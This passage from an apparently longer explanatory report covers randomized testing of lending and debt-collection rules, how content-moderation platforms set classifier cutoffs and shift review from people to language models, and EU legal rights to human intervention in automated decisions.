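Chance makes such small differences hard to detect. The gap in total profit between two groups of 10,000 applicants would typically vary by about $89,000. The lender can reduce this to about $30,000 by comparing only applicants who score from 640 to 659, since both rules treat everyone else the same. Even so, 50 defaults in 500 loans are consistent with a true default rate of anywhere from about 8% to 13%, a range that includes the break-even rate. Distinguishing 10% from 9.1% would take roughly 4,200 extra loans. The lender might reasonably decide that a difference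 of $40 per loan doesn't justify the wait.

Large mistakes show up much sooner. If a quarter of the 500 extra borrowers defaulted, the result would be obvious, and the loss would be $350,000. Lowering the cutoff for everyone over the same five months would lose about $3.5 million.

### Debt collection at GE Capital

A lender earns nothing from applicants it refuses, so the effect of lowering the cutoff is the profit on the extra loans. Debt collectors need a comparison group more than lenders do, because many late customers pay without a reminder.

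For example, one customer owes $400 and has a 90% chance of paying, which a phone call raises to 92%. Another owes $750, and a call raises the chance from 30% to 40%. Calls to customers like the first are followed by larger payments, $368 on average against $300, but the call itself adds $8 in the first case and $75 in the second. A collections department that ranked its calls by the payments that followed would wrongly put the first customer ahead of the second.

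GE Capital, which ran credit cards for large American retailers, built a system called PAYMENT to make this choice. *Managing Consumer Credit Delinquency in the US Economy* (Makuch, Dodge and colleagues, 1992) describes how they estimated the effect of different collection methods, then used linear programming, a mathematical technique for allocating limited resources, to get the most from the company's collectors. According to the American Economic Association's *The quiet revolution in debt collection* (2017), PAYMENT chose between a taped message, a live call and no action. It might take no action on a low-risk customer who had missed two payments, but assign a live caller to someone with a mixed credit history who owed at least $750 and hadn't paid for three months.

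For the test, GE Capital randomly divided more than 100,000 overdue accounts into three groups (Drozd and Serrano-Padial, *Modeling the Revolving Revolution*, 2016). PAYMENT managed 60% of them, the collections department handled 20% as usual, and the remaining 20% got a live call. PAYMENT recovered about 7% more than either other group. Including the money it saved by recommending no action more often, its advantage was about 9%.

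PAYMENT beat both groups by about the same margin, so the managers' judgment apparently recovered no more than calling everyone would have, though the managers may have spent less. Giving 60% of accounts to an untested system would be reckless for new loans but is much safer in collections, because the money is already owed, results arrive within months, and the company can treat an account differently the next month.

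Makuch and colleagues, who built the system, report that it reduced annual losses by about $37 million. GE Capital collected about $400 million a year from overdue accounts at the time, and 9% of that is $36 million, so the figure may be the test result scaled up to the whole business. They also report improved customer goodwill but, as Drozd and Serrano-Padial note, don't say how much it improved.

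The choice of outcome can make a collections test look better than it was. Drozd and Serrano-Padial describe a large American bank that sent every account in its control group to litigation and used a model to select accounts in the other group. The response rate to its arbitration letters rose from 24% to 40% in the segment that the model rated most likely to respond. But the number of responses can fall even when the rate among selected customers rises. If the bank had written to 1,000 customers before and now wrote only to the 400 most likely to respond, responses would have fallen from 240 to 160. The bank also estimated that write-offs fell by $217 per account, which is a more useful measure because it includes the customers who received no letter.

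### Approving marginal applicants at random

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, ran a similar test of approvals with a South African lender whose managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. The loans typically lasted four months, at an annual rate of 200%. In late 2004, staff at eight branches approved 1,405 new applicants and sorted the rest into 705 clear refusals and 787 marginal ones. Software then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for staff to approve, giving those with better credit scores a higher chance. The other 462 remained refused.

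Staff approved only 172 (53%) of the 325 marginal applicants they were told to approve, because they had financial reasons to avoid risky loans. The results show what happens when managers encourage staff to be more lenient. The 172 loans are not a random sample of marginal applicants, so software that approved all 325 might have done worse.

| Loans | Number | Repaid in full | Profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
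| Marginal | 172 | 71.5% | 201 rand |
| Ordinary | 1,405 | 76.4% | 284 rand |
| Marginal, lower credit scores | 85 | 75.3% | 197 rand |
| Ordinary, lower credit scores | 295 | 69.2% | 147 rand |

The marginal loans earned about $32 each after staff costs, compared with $45 for ordinary loans, a gap that could be due to chance. The cutoff should depend on whether the extra loans earn enough to be worth making, even if they earn less than other loans, and the lender's managers judged that they easily did. Among applicants with lower credit scores, the loans that staff had first refused did at least as well as those they had approved. The numbers are small, but staff seem to have been poor at telling good risks from bad in that group.

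Karlan and Zinman also studied the borrowers, which few lenders do. A survey firm that didn't know about the experiment interviewed 626 of the 787 households six to 12 months later. Applicants whom the software had selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the control group, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. They scored somewhat worse on mental health, mainly because of stress. After about two years, they were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower.

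These comparisons include everyone the software selected, whether or not they got a loan, so the effect on actual borrowers would be about twice as large. That implies an employment gain of more than 20 percentage points from loans with a median size of $127. Karlan and Zinman suggest that borrowers used the money to keep their jobs, for example by paying for transport. The effect is still surprisingly large, and they call for replications before anyone generalizes from one lender.

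### Guessing how refused applicants would have performed

Lenders that make no random approvals often use *reject inference*, a statistical estimate of how refused applicants would have performed. One common method, *parceling*, groups applicants by score range. If 10% of accepted applicants in a range defaulted, the lender might assume that 15% of the refused ones would have, label that share of them as defaulters and add them to the data for its next model. A higher rate is reasonable because staff may have refused some people for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment. But the lender can't confirm from its own records that 15% is the right figure.

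In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check such guesses because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random. They trained models that handled refused applicants in different ways. For each model, they then calculated the default rate among the randomly approved applicants it rated safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

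| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Default rate among those rated safest |
|---|---|
| Label them all as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Parceling | 24.0% |
| Ignore them | 23.9% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 23.5% |
| Label only the clearest cases, in several rounds | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues proposed the last method. They tested nine methods, and five ranked below ignoring refused applicants on four performance measures combined.

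Lenders have more to gain from correcting how they evaluate a model than from correcting how they train it. In a simulation, testing a model only on accepted applicants gave a predicted default rate of about 1%, when the true rate was 21%. To include refused applicants in the test, Kozodoi and colleagues give each one a provisional chance of default, draw possible outcomes many times and average the results. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the predicted default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimate that better evaluation could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with about 2 cents for better training, though these figures depend on assumed loan terms.

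Random approvals are still better evidence, and without them Kozodoi and colleagues could not have ranked the reject inference methods on real loans. The default rate was 39% among accepted applicants and 66% among those approved at random. The data set contains 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 refused ones. Even if every refused applicant had defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58%, so the random sample must represent a riskier pool than the data set does. Monedo had historically accepted only 20% to 40% of applicants. At those acceptance rates, an overall default rate of 66% would mean that refused applicants defaulted about 73% to 84% of the time. A lender that applied reject inference to the counts in the data set would have the wrong mix of applicants, whichever method it chose.

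The lender would lose about $158,000 on the 1,967 random loans, assuming it recovered half of what defaulters owed and the loans had the average terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume ($375 at 17% interest). A lender that only wants to move its cutoff a little can spend much less by randomly approving people who score between the old and new cutoffs. This won't show how its model performs on the applicants it rates worst, but the lender doesn't need to know that to choose between the two cutoffs.

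### Fixed and adaptive tests

An *adaptive test* moves customers toward whichever rule is doing better, while a fixed test keeps each rule's share of customers the same until the end. According to Drozd and Serrano-Padial, the credit-scoring company FICO had developed early versions of adaptive testing in collections for the retailer Montgomery Ward and the bank Wells Fargo by the mid-1970s.

Suppose one reminder gets 20% of late customers to pay and a new one gets 25%. A fixed test that sends each to 5,000 customers produces 2,250 payments. An adaptive test might split the first 2,000 customers evenly and then send the new reminder to 90% of the other 8,000, which produces 2,410 payments. That is 160 more, but the estimate of the difference between the reminders is less precise because only 1,800 customers get the old one.

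Adaptive tests suit reminders because customers respond within days. They are much less useful for approvals. In the example with cutoffs of 660 and 640, the lender would have assigned all 100,000 applicants before it had a full year's results for any of them, so those results would come too late to change the assignments. The lender could use missed first payments instead, but the cutoff with the fewest missed first payments may not have the fewest defaults.

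Changing each rule's share of customers can also create a false difference between the rules if economic conditions change during the test. Two rules might perform identically, with a default rate of 5% in normal times and 10% in a recession. The lender makes 5,000 loans under each rule before the recession, then 9,000 under the challenger and 1,000 under the champion during it. The challenger's default rate is then 8.2% and the champion's is 5.8%, only because a larger share of the challenger's loans dates from the recession. The lender can avoid this error by comparing loans made in the same month and assigning each rule enough customers every month for that comparison.

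### Short tests, changing conditions and the law

Short tests of approval cutoffs make lenient cutoffs look better than they are, because borrowers pay interest from the first month and defaults come later. If only 20 of the 50 extra defaults in the example had occurred within the first six months, a six-month test would show a default rate of 4% on the extra loans, well below break-even, and the lender would adopt a cutoff that loses money. In collections, a short test may instead make harsh methods look better than they are, because a threatening letter can bring in a payment this month but drive the customer away next year.

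A longer test gives better evidence about defaults but takes longer to reflect a change in the economy. Khoei found that automated car lending did much worse after the pandemic began. A test completed in 2019 would not have shown this decline. After replacing the current rule with a challenger, a lender can keep using the old rule for perhaps 5% of applicants so that it can compare the two when conditions change.

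The law also restricts what lenders can test. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending by race, sex and certain other characteristics, and the Fair Housing Act also prohibits discrimination in home loans. Random assignment doesn't use these characteristics, but the challenger itself can't use them either. Trying a stricter rule only in certain neighborhoods could sort applicants by race. A challenger can also be more profitable overall while refusing one group more often, so the lender should compare approval rates by group before promoting it.

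Fairness to individuals matters too. In its experiment, the South African lender refused nobody it would normally have approved. This made the experiment easier to defend, but it also meant the lender couldn't learn whether it was already approving some people it should have refused.

### Tests that only ever reduce review

Lenders can test the amount of human review the same way they test an approval cutoff, but a lender that wants to save money will mostly propose challengers with less review. Suppose it reviews 5% of applications and tests 4%, then 3%, 2% and 1%. Each step saves $4,000 a month in reviewers' time and adds $10,000 a month in losses. If monthly results vary by $30,000 by chance, a short test is unlikely to detect the added losses, and the lender may promote every challenger because it costs less to run and its losses don't seem higher. If it does, it will end up $24,000 a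 month worse off, after counting the savings.

Testing 1% directly against 5% would make the accumulated loss easier to detect. To find out whether 5% was too low, the lender would need a challenger with a wider review band, say 8%. GE Capital's test did include a group with more human attention, in which everyone received a live call, and it showed that the extra calls weren't worth making.

AT&T Capital, a leasing company, began automating its small-ticket business in 1992. *Automating Credit and Collections Decisions at AT&T Capital Corporation* reports that software came to make 73% of the credit decisions there. That figure doesn't show whether the company would have earned more at 60% or 90%. Only a test comparing groups with automation rates above and below 73% could show that.

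If one group has more cases to review, it also needs more reviewers. Otherwise the staff will have to hurry, and the test will understate how well a properly staffed team could do.

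## Classifier confidence and human review in content moderation

Facebook, Instagram and TikTok use *classifiers*, models that estimate how likely a post is to break a particular rule, and set cutoffs on the scores much as a fraud team does. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but a social network can learn whether a post broke its rules only by having someone read and judge it. Because the platforms have less evidence about their errors, their cutoffs depend more on how they weigh free expression against harm.

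### One post, several scores

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates posts in two stages, according to its *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Models first predict whether a post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence. A separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer.

A video of a street protest might get these hypothetical scores:

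| Policy | Score | Cutoff for review | Cutoff for removal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Review |
| Hate speech | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.95 | No action |
| Spam | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.85 | No action |

The strictest result applies, so the video goes to a reviewer. Each additional policy is another check that a harmless post can fail. If each of 20 classifiers wrongly removes one harmless post in 1,000, and no two remove the same post, together they wrongly remove 2% of harmless posts.

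Demotion looks like a sensible compromise for middling scores, but it is often not the best choice. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, A the harm it does if it does break them and stays up, and B the cost of removing it if it is harmless. Leaving it up costs pA on average, and removing it costs (1 − p)B. If demotion cuts the audience by a share d, and both costs are proportional to the audience, it costs

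(1 − d)pA + d(1 − p)B.

The expected harm from demoting a post is a weighted average of the expected harms from removing it and leaving it up, so it can't be lower than both. Demotion is more useful as a temporary measure until a person has reviewed the post, or when a harmless post can still reach the author's friends while a harmful one is kept from the strangers its harm depends on. Demotion is also hard to challenge. Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023) describes posts and accounts that became much less visible without notice to their owners.

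If a new post closely matches one that Meta has already found to break its rules, software acts on it without a new assessment. This allows one decision to cover thousands of copies, but a mistaken decision can remove thousands of harmless posts.

### Which posts reach a person first

Meta decides which posts get human review based partly on how likely they are to pose a serious threat and how many people are likely to see them, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023). Meta declined to tell Axios how many user reports get no human review.

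A simple way to combine these criteria is to multiply the chance of a violation by its severity and by the number of views still to come. The severity figures below are arbitrary units of harm per 1,000 views.

| Post | Chance of violation | Severity | Views to come | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.90 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Threat that went viral yesterday | 0.80 | 20 | 500 | 8 |
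| Fake investment offer | 0.60 | 5 | 40,000 | 120 |
| Call for violence | 0.30 | 20 | 10,000 | 60 |

A queue ordered by confidence alone would put the insult first, even though its expected harm is lowest. Yesterday's threat also ranks low on expected harm because most of its audience has already seen it. Reviewing a post becomes much less useful as the post waits, unlike reviewing a lender's file.

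Ranking posts by audience size disadvantages small communities. A threat written in a minority language may have only 300 readers, and the person it names may be one of them. Such a post will stay near the bottom of the queue unless the platform gives severity enough weight.

### Lower cutoffs in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and a colleague (2023), in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments*, reported that Meta lowered the level of certainty at which its automatic filters hid a comment. Meta normally required 80% certainty of a violation, but lowered this to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories alone. A December 2023 letter from Senator Warren's office to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, repeats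 the article's figures.

Under the earlier formula for a single cutoff without reviewers, B/(A + B), these cutoffs imply very different ratios of B, the loss from hiding a harmless comment, to A, the loss from missing a violation.

| Where | Cutoff | Harmless share at the cutoff, if scores are calibrated | Implied B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Much of the Middle East | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
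| Palestinian territories | 25% | 75% | 0.33 |

Under the usual setting, Meta acted as though wrongly hiding a comment was four times as bad as missing a violation. For Palestinian users, it acted as though wrongly hiding a comment was a third as bad as missing a violation. Meta changed the relative weight of the two errors twelvefold without changing the model or the written rule.

A belief that each hateful comment did more harm during a war could justify the lower cutoff, but a larger number of hateful comments would not by itself, because a calibrated score already reflects how common violations are. A flaw in the scores could also justify it. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools struggled with the Palestinian Arabic dialect. If the model scored violations in that dialect too low, a lower cutoff could have made enforcement more equal. But if it mistook ordinary phrases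 for threats, the lower cutoff made an existing bias worse. Meta could have found out by having people who read the dialect judge a random sample of comments that scored between 25% and 40%.

Meta also lowered a separate cutoff, for removing graphic images from Israel and Gaza. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals, says in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision that Meta had not restored the old level by December 11, two months later. The case concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital. Software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier was highly confident of a violation. After the Board selected the case, Meta called the video borderline and restored it with a warning screen.

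An appeal that depends on the original classifier's score can't correct that classifier's most confident mistakes. It also distorts the statistics, because a platform that estimates its errors from successful appeals will count each automatic rejection as a correct removal. (The next section covers when the law requires a person to take part in decisions on complaints.)

The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary measures that put safety first, and that Meta had reduced the effect of some mistakes by withholding *strikes*, the penalties that can lead to an account's suspension. But it doubted whether the classifiers could send a graphic video to human reviewers when the caption condemned the violence, and if they couldn't, more reviewers would not have helped.

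### Higher cutoffs after January 2025

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed a post, and would use them to search only for illegal and high-severity violations. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user report before acting. Zuckerberg described this as a tradeoff that would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

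Mistaken removals in the United States then fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to the R Street Institute's *Meta’s Bet on Decentralized Moderation Could Be Working*. Meta said the higher confidence requirement was one of the main reasons. It had also audited its automated systems and switched off some that made too many mistakes.

EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that total removals also fell between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 7.4 million to 3.4 million for hateful conduct and from 7.9 million to 5.1 million for bullying. A platform that removes half as many posts at the same accuracy will make half as many mistaken removals. A higher cutoff should also have made the remaining removals more accurate, but the published figures don't show by how much, because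 the count of mistakes covers one country and a different period.

Meta changed its written rules at the same time. It dropped some restrictions on criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Removals therefore fell partly because some posts no longer broke any rule, and the figures don't show how much of the drop was due to the cutoff.

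Meta's evidence that little harm slipped through is that *prevalence*, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts, stayed about the same in most areas. But this estimate depends on how reviewers label a sample. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), prevalence for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributes to better reviewer training and workflows. The amount of nudity may not have changed. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same posts as the enforcement AI, the estimate will be too low.

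### How many removals, and how many reviews

By August 2025, TikTok's automated systems removed over 85% of the violating content it took down, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. It would be easy to read this as a review rate of 15%, but the figure covers only removals and leaves out everything that a person examined and left up. Two hypothetical platforms could report the same percentage with very different amounts of human review:

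| | Platform X | Platform Y |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed automatically | 850 | 850 |
| Posts sent to reviewers | 300 | 3,000 |
| Posts removed by reviewers | 150 | 150 |
| Share of removals automated | 85% | 85% |
| Share of these posts that a person decided | 26% | 78% |

Platform Y could stop reviewing 2,000 of the posts that its reviewers now clear without changing its published figure.

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes more data available by requiring platforms to tell users why they restricted a post and whether they used automation, and to publish regular reports on their moderation. The notices to users can show whether software is making a growing share of restrictions, but they have a similar limit. No one can calculate a review rate from them, because a platform doesn't send a notice when a reviewer examines a post and doesn't restrict it.

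Reports under the Act must also include indicators of automated tools' accuracy, but the meaning of an error rate depends on how the platform defines an error. If a platform counts only the removals it reversed on appeal, it will miss every mistake that nobody appealed. Comparing error rates between platforms is risky because they may define errors differently.

Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is a share of all content, so the share of removals that were wrong could be much higher. If Meta removed 1% of all content, and wrongly removed 0.1%, one removal in ten was wrong. The number of mistakes could also be large, because people produced hundreds of billions of posts and comments in that quarter, and 0.1% of 300 billion is 300 million. Meta adds that false positives more than doubled for a very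 brief period in late 2025 because of a software bug.

Job cuts are an even less direct measure of human review, because people elsewhere may take over the work. TikTok planned to cut several hundred of its roughly 2,500 British staff in 2025, Mezha reported, and RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) describes plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, after several rounds of cuts in Singapore. TikTok has attributed cuts partly to new technology, but it also wanted to concentrate work in fewer places, and the Dublin plan might send more of it to outside companies.

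Moderation is nevertheless clearly becoming more automated. Deeplinks' *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) reports that many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It became the norm even though digital rights advocates had urged platforms to keep it temporary. YouTube did bring human reviewers back later in 2020, as a later section describes.

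### Language models in place of reviewers at Meta

The older classifiers mostly selected posts for human review. Meta now also uses large language models to review those posts. In May 2025 it described such models as "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025).

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), these vendors include Accenture, which supplied human moderators. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

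In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently beaten existing systems in every test. A fixed rule would make exceptions of the highest-risk decisions and leave them to people. These include reports to law enforcement and final appeals when Meta disables an account.

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta. That figure covers requests for human review, not all posts or removals. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, Meta aimed for language models to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. If people once received 1,000 requests for one of those types, replacing half would leave them 500, and replacing 90%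 would leave them 100, a further cut of four-fifths.

Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and was meant to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied this and said it was improving quality. The two motives are compatible, but a company that wanted only quality would keep human reviewers wherever they made better decisions, while one that needed savings might accept slightly worse decisions.

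One good reason to want machine reviewers is that moderation can harm the people who do it. Contract workers in Kenya sued Meta over post-traumatic stress and other serious psychological problems after reviewing disturbing posts for $1.50 an hour, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh, a Vietnamese newspaper. In the formula for the review band, the cost of a review should include that harm as well as the wage.

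Machines could also review posts that nobody reviews now. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered about 80 languages. In a language with no reviewers, even a mediocre model might be an improvement. But Meta tests its systems against its most experienced reviewers, and it probably has few or none in the languages it is adding, so its evidence is likely to be weakest for those languages, where the systems could help most.

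The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the models also learned from people's past decisions. Slang and rules change, so Meta will need new human judgments to train and check the models even if people no longer decide most cases.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta says that in internal tests, its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and caught 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that press accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included, and that nobody has independently verified the results.

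The definition of a mistake matters a great deal. If it means wrongly removing a harmless post, the new systems are better in both respects, which Meta couldn't have achieved just by moving a cutoff. But if mistakes include missed violations, the same two percentages are compatible with more wrongful removals. Here is a hypothetical test on posts that include 100 violations:

| | Human reviewers | AI system |
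|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 80 | 88 |
| Violations missed | 20 | 12 |
| Harmless posts removed | 20 | 23 |
| Total mistakes | 40 | 35 |

The AI system catches 10% more violations and makes about 13% fewer mistakes, yet it removes 15% more harmless posts.

Overall accuracy can also improve while accuracy falls for some users. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of cases, or 800 of 8,000 in English and 200 of 2,000 in other languages. If the AI makes 570 mistakes in English and 300 in the other languages, it makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the other languages.

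Even with a lower error rate everywhere, an automated system could make more mistakes in total than people did, because it may make more decisions. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision, its total exceeds theirs once it makes about 15% more decisions. A model may also repeat the same error, such as removing a harmless slogan every time it appears, whereas many tired reviewers will misjudge different posts.

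### Employees' accounts and takedown counts

Several Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that AI was wrongly removing posts, especially in languages other than English. Some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size, as Infobae reports, and users found it harder to reach anyone who could reverse a decision. Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) adds that Meta combines language models with older classifiers, and that even employees struggle to tell why the system made some decisions.

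The employees are good sources on staffing and on how appeals work inside the company. Their accounts can't establish an error rate, because each employee sees only a small part of the system and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. The accounts also don't isolate the effect of AI. If Meta cut its appeals staff while installing a more accurate model, wrongful removals could become less common but harder to reverse.

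Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. Arab48 attributes all of them to Meta's platforms, but Infobae attributes 514. The group recorded 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so by Infobae's figure the monthly rate there rose about fivefold.

That rise could reflect more wrongful removals, more publicity for the group or more elections and protests. Not all the incidents are errors. Meta says most of its account removals in Brazil, one of the countries counted, followed court orders or election rules. Infobae reports that only 98 of the 296 incidents with a reported appeal had a documented reply, and it is unknown whether people wrote those replies. The lack of documented replies fits the employees' complaint about appeals, though users may not have told the group about every reply.

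In 2023, Human Rights Watch asked the public for examples of censorship related to Israel and Palestine. It checked the evidence for each and documented 1,050 cases, of which 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine, but warned that this distribution did not necessarily match that of censorship as a whole. Verified cases like these can prove that a type of mistake happens and suggest where to look for more, but they can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many similar posts stayed up or how many affected people never complained.

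### What an independent test would need

After Meta's March announcement, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who co-chair the Oversight Board, called on the company in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* to publish its test results and regularly audit its systems' actual performance. They also want independent oversight. Publishing the results would clarify what Meta counts as a mistake, but Meta would still choose the test cases.

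An independent tester would instead draw a random sample from Meta's decisions, including posts that Meta removed, demoted and left up, and appeals that software rejected. Outsiders can't do this alone, because they can't see the removed posts. Violations are rare among posts left up. Graphic violence accounted for about 0.15% of views on Facebook in late 2025, so a simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain only about 15 views of it. The tester should therefore sample high-scoring posts more heavily and weight the results, as in the audits described earlier.

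People who know the language and the local politics should then judge each post blind. Some posts have no clear answer. If two expert panels disagree about 10% of the sample, a difference between error rates of 10% and 8.7% may reflect the choice of panel more than the AI's performance. The tester should therefore publish the disagreements too, and report wrongful removals separately from missed violations.

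Results for each language matter more than another overall average. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* also calls for continual evaluation of how automated systems treat the users most at risk. Confirming a fall in mistakes from 10% to 8.7% would take about 7,900 human decisions and 7,900 AI decisions in each language, while detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take only about 700 of each. A tester could therefore check 20 languages for serious harm with fewer decisions than it would need to verify Meta's claim in two.

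The test would also need repeating whenever the model changes, because results for one model don't apply to the next. Heise online reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation before it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

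## Legal rights to human intervention

A company may have to send more cases to people than its cheapest review band would, because laws give its customers some right to a human decision. These laws differ mainly in when a person has to step in. Some require a person before any decision, some only before a refusal, and others only if the customer asks afterwards.

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions, refuses 100 applicants and gets five appeals. The table shows what happens if the lender's software makes every decision the law allows it to.

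| The law requires a person to | Cases a person decides | Automation rate | Review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part in every decision | 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
| Take part in every refusal | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Reconsider a decision on request | 5 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the five appeals are counted as human decisions. A lender that counted only first decisions would report an automation rate of 100%. The figure in the middle row is correct only if people confirm every refusal the software proposes. If they overturned a fifth, the software would need to propose 125 refusals for 100 to stand, and the review rate would be 12.5%.

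Few laws require a person to be involved in every decision, and the best-known one has exceptions that can reduce this requirement to a right to human intervention on request.

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three conditions hold:

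- there is a decision about an individual
- the decision rests solely on automated processing
- it has legal effects for that person, or similarly significant ones

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a significant effect. A blocked $30 card payment probably isn't significant enough to qualify. Article 22 doesn't distinguish refusals from approvals, although someone whose loan is approved has little reason to contest the decision.

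According to European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it*, Article 22 generally prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, face stricter limits.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorizes the automation, that law must contain suitable safeguards. If all 1,000 applicants to an online lender validly consented, the lender would therefore move from the first row of the table to the last, and its minimum review rate would fall from 100% to 0.5%.

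The contract exception is narrow because the company has to show that automation is necessary, not just cheaper. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* explains that a court can ask whether a person could have made the decision equally well. A lender that receives 50,000 applications a day has a stronger case for automation than one that receives 50.

### When the score is the decision

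A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency (C-634/21). A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and SCHUFA gave her only a general outline. It argued that the lenders made the decisions and it only supplied them with information.

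The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The Court reasoned that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because SCHUFA would say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

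Suppose 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have low scores, and its staff refuse 98 of them. The lender might report that people made every decision, but the scoring agency may have already made 100 automated decisions before the staff received the files. If so, the agency would need an exception under Article 22. An American mortgage lender that rejects every application Fannie Mae's software refers would probably be in a similar position if it operated in Europe.

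The ruling sets no limit on how much staff can rely on the score. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show whether staff read the files, so a lender would need other evidence, such as blind second reviews.

In February 2025, the Court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what explanation people are owed for automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the scoring company claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation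 against the company's interest in secrecy.

If an applicant learns that €200 more in recorded monthly income would have changed the result, she can check whether the agency left out pay from a part-time job. Without that information, she doesn't know whether an appeal is worth making.

### The proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) both objected that this would be a move away from a general ban on fully automated decisions.

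The most important change for review rates is that, for contracts, a company would no longer have to show that only software could make the decision.

In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states' first compromise text had dropped the change to Article 22. But a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated May 21, includes the point about contracts in a recital, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation. The recital also describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, so the draft seems to keep the old principle while widening an exception.

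The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers the definition of personal data, research, cookies and other subjects, but not Article 22, so it doesn't show whether the May wording survived.

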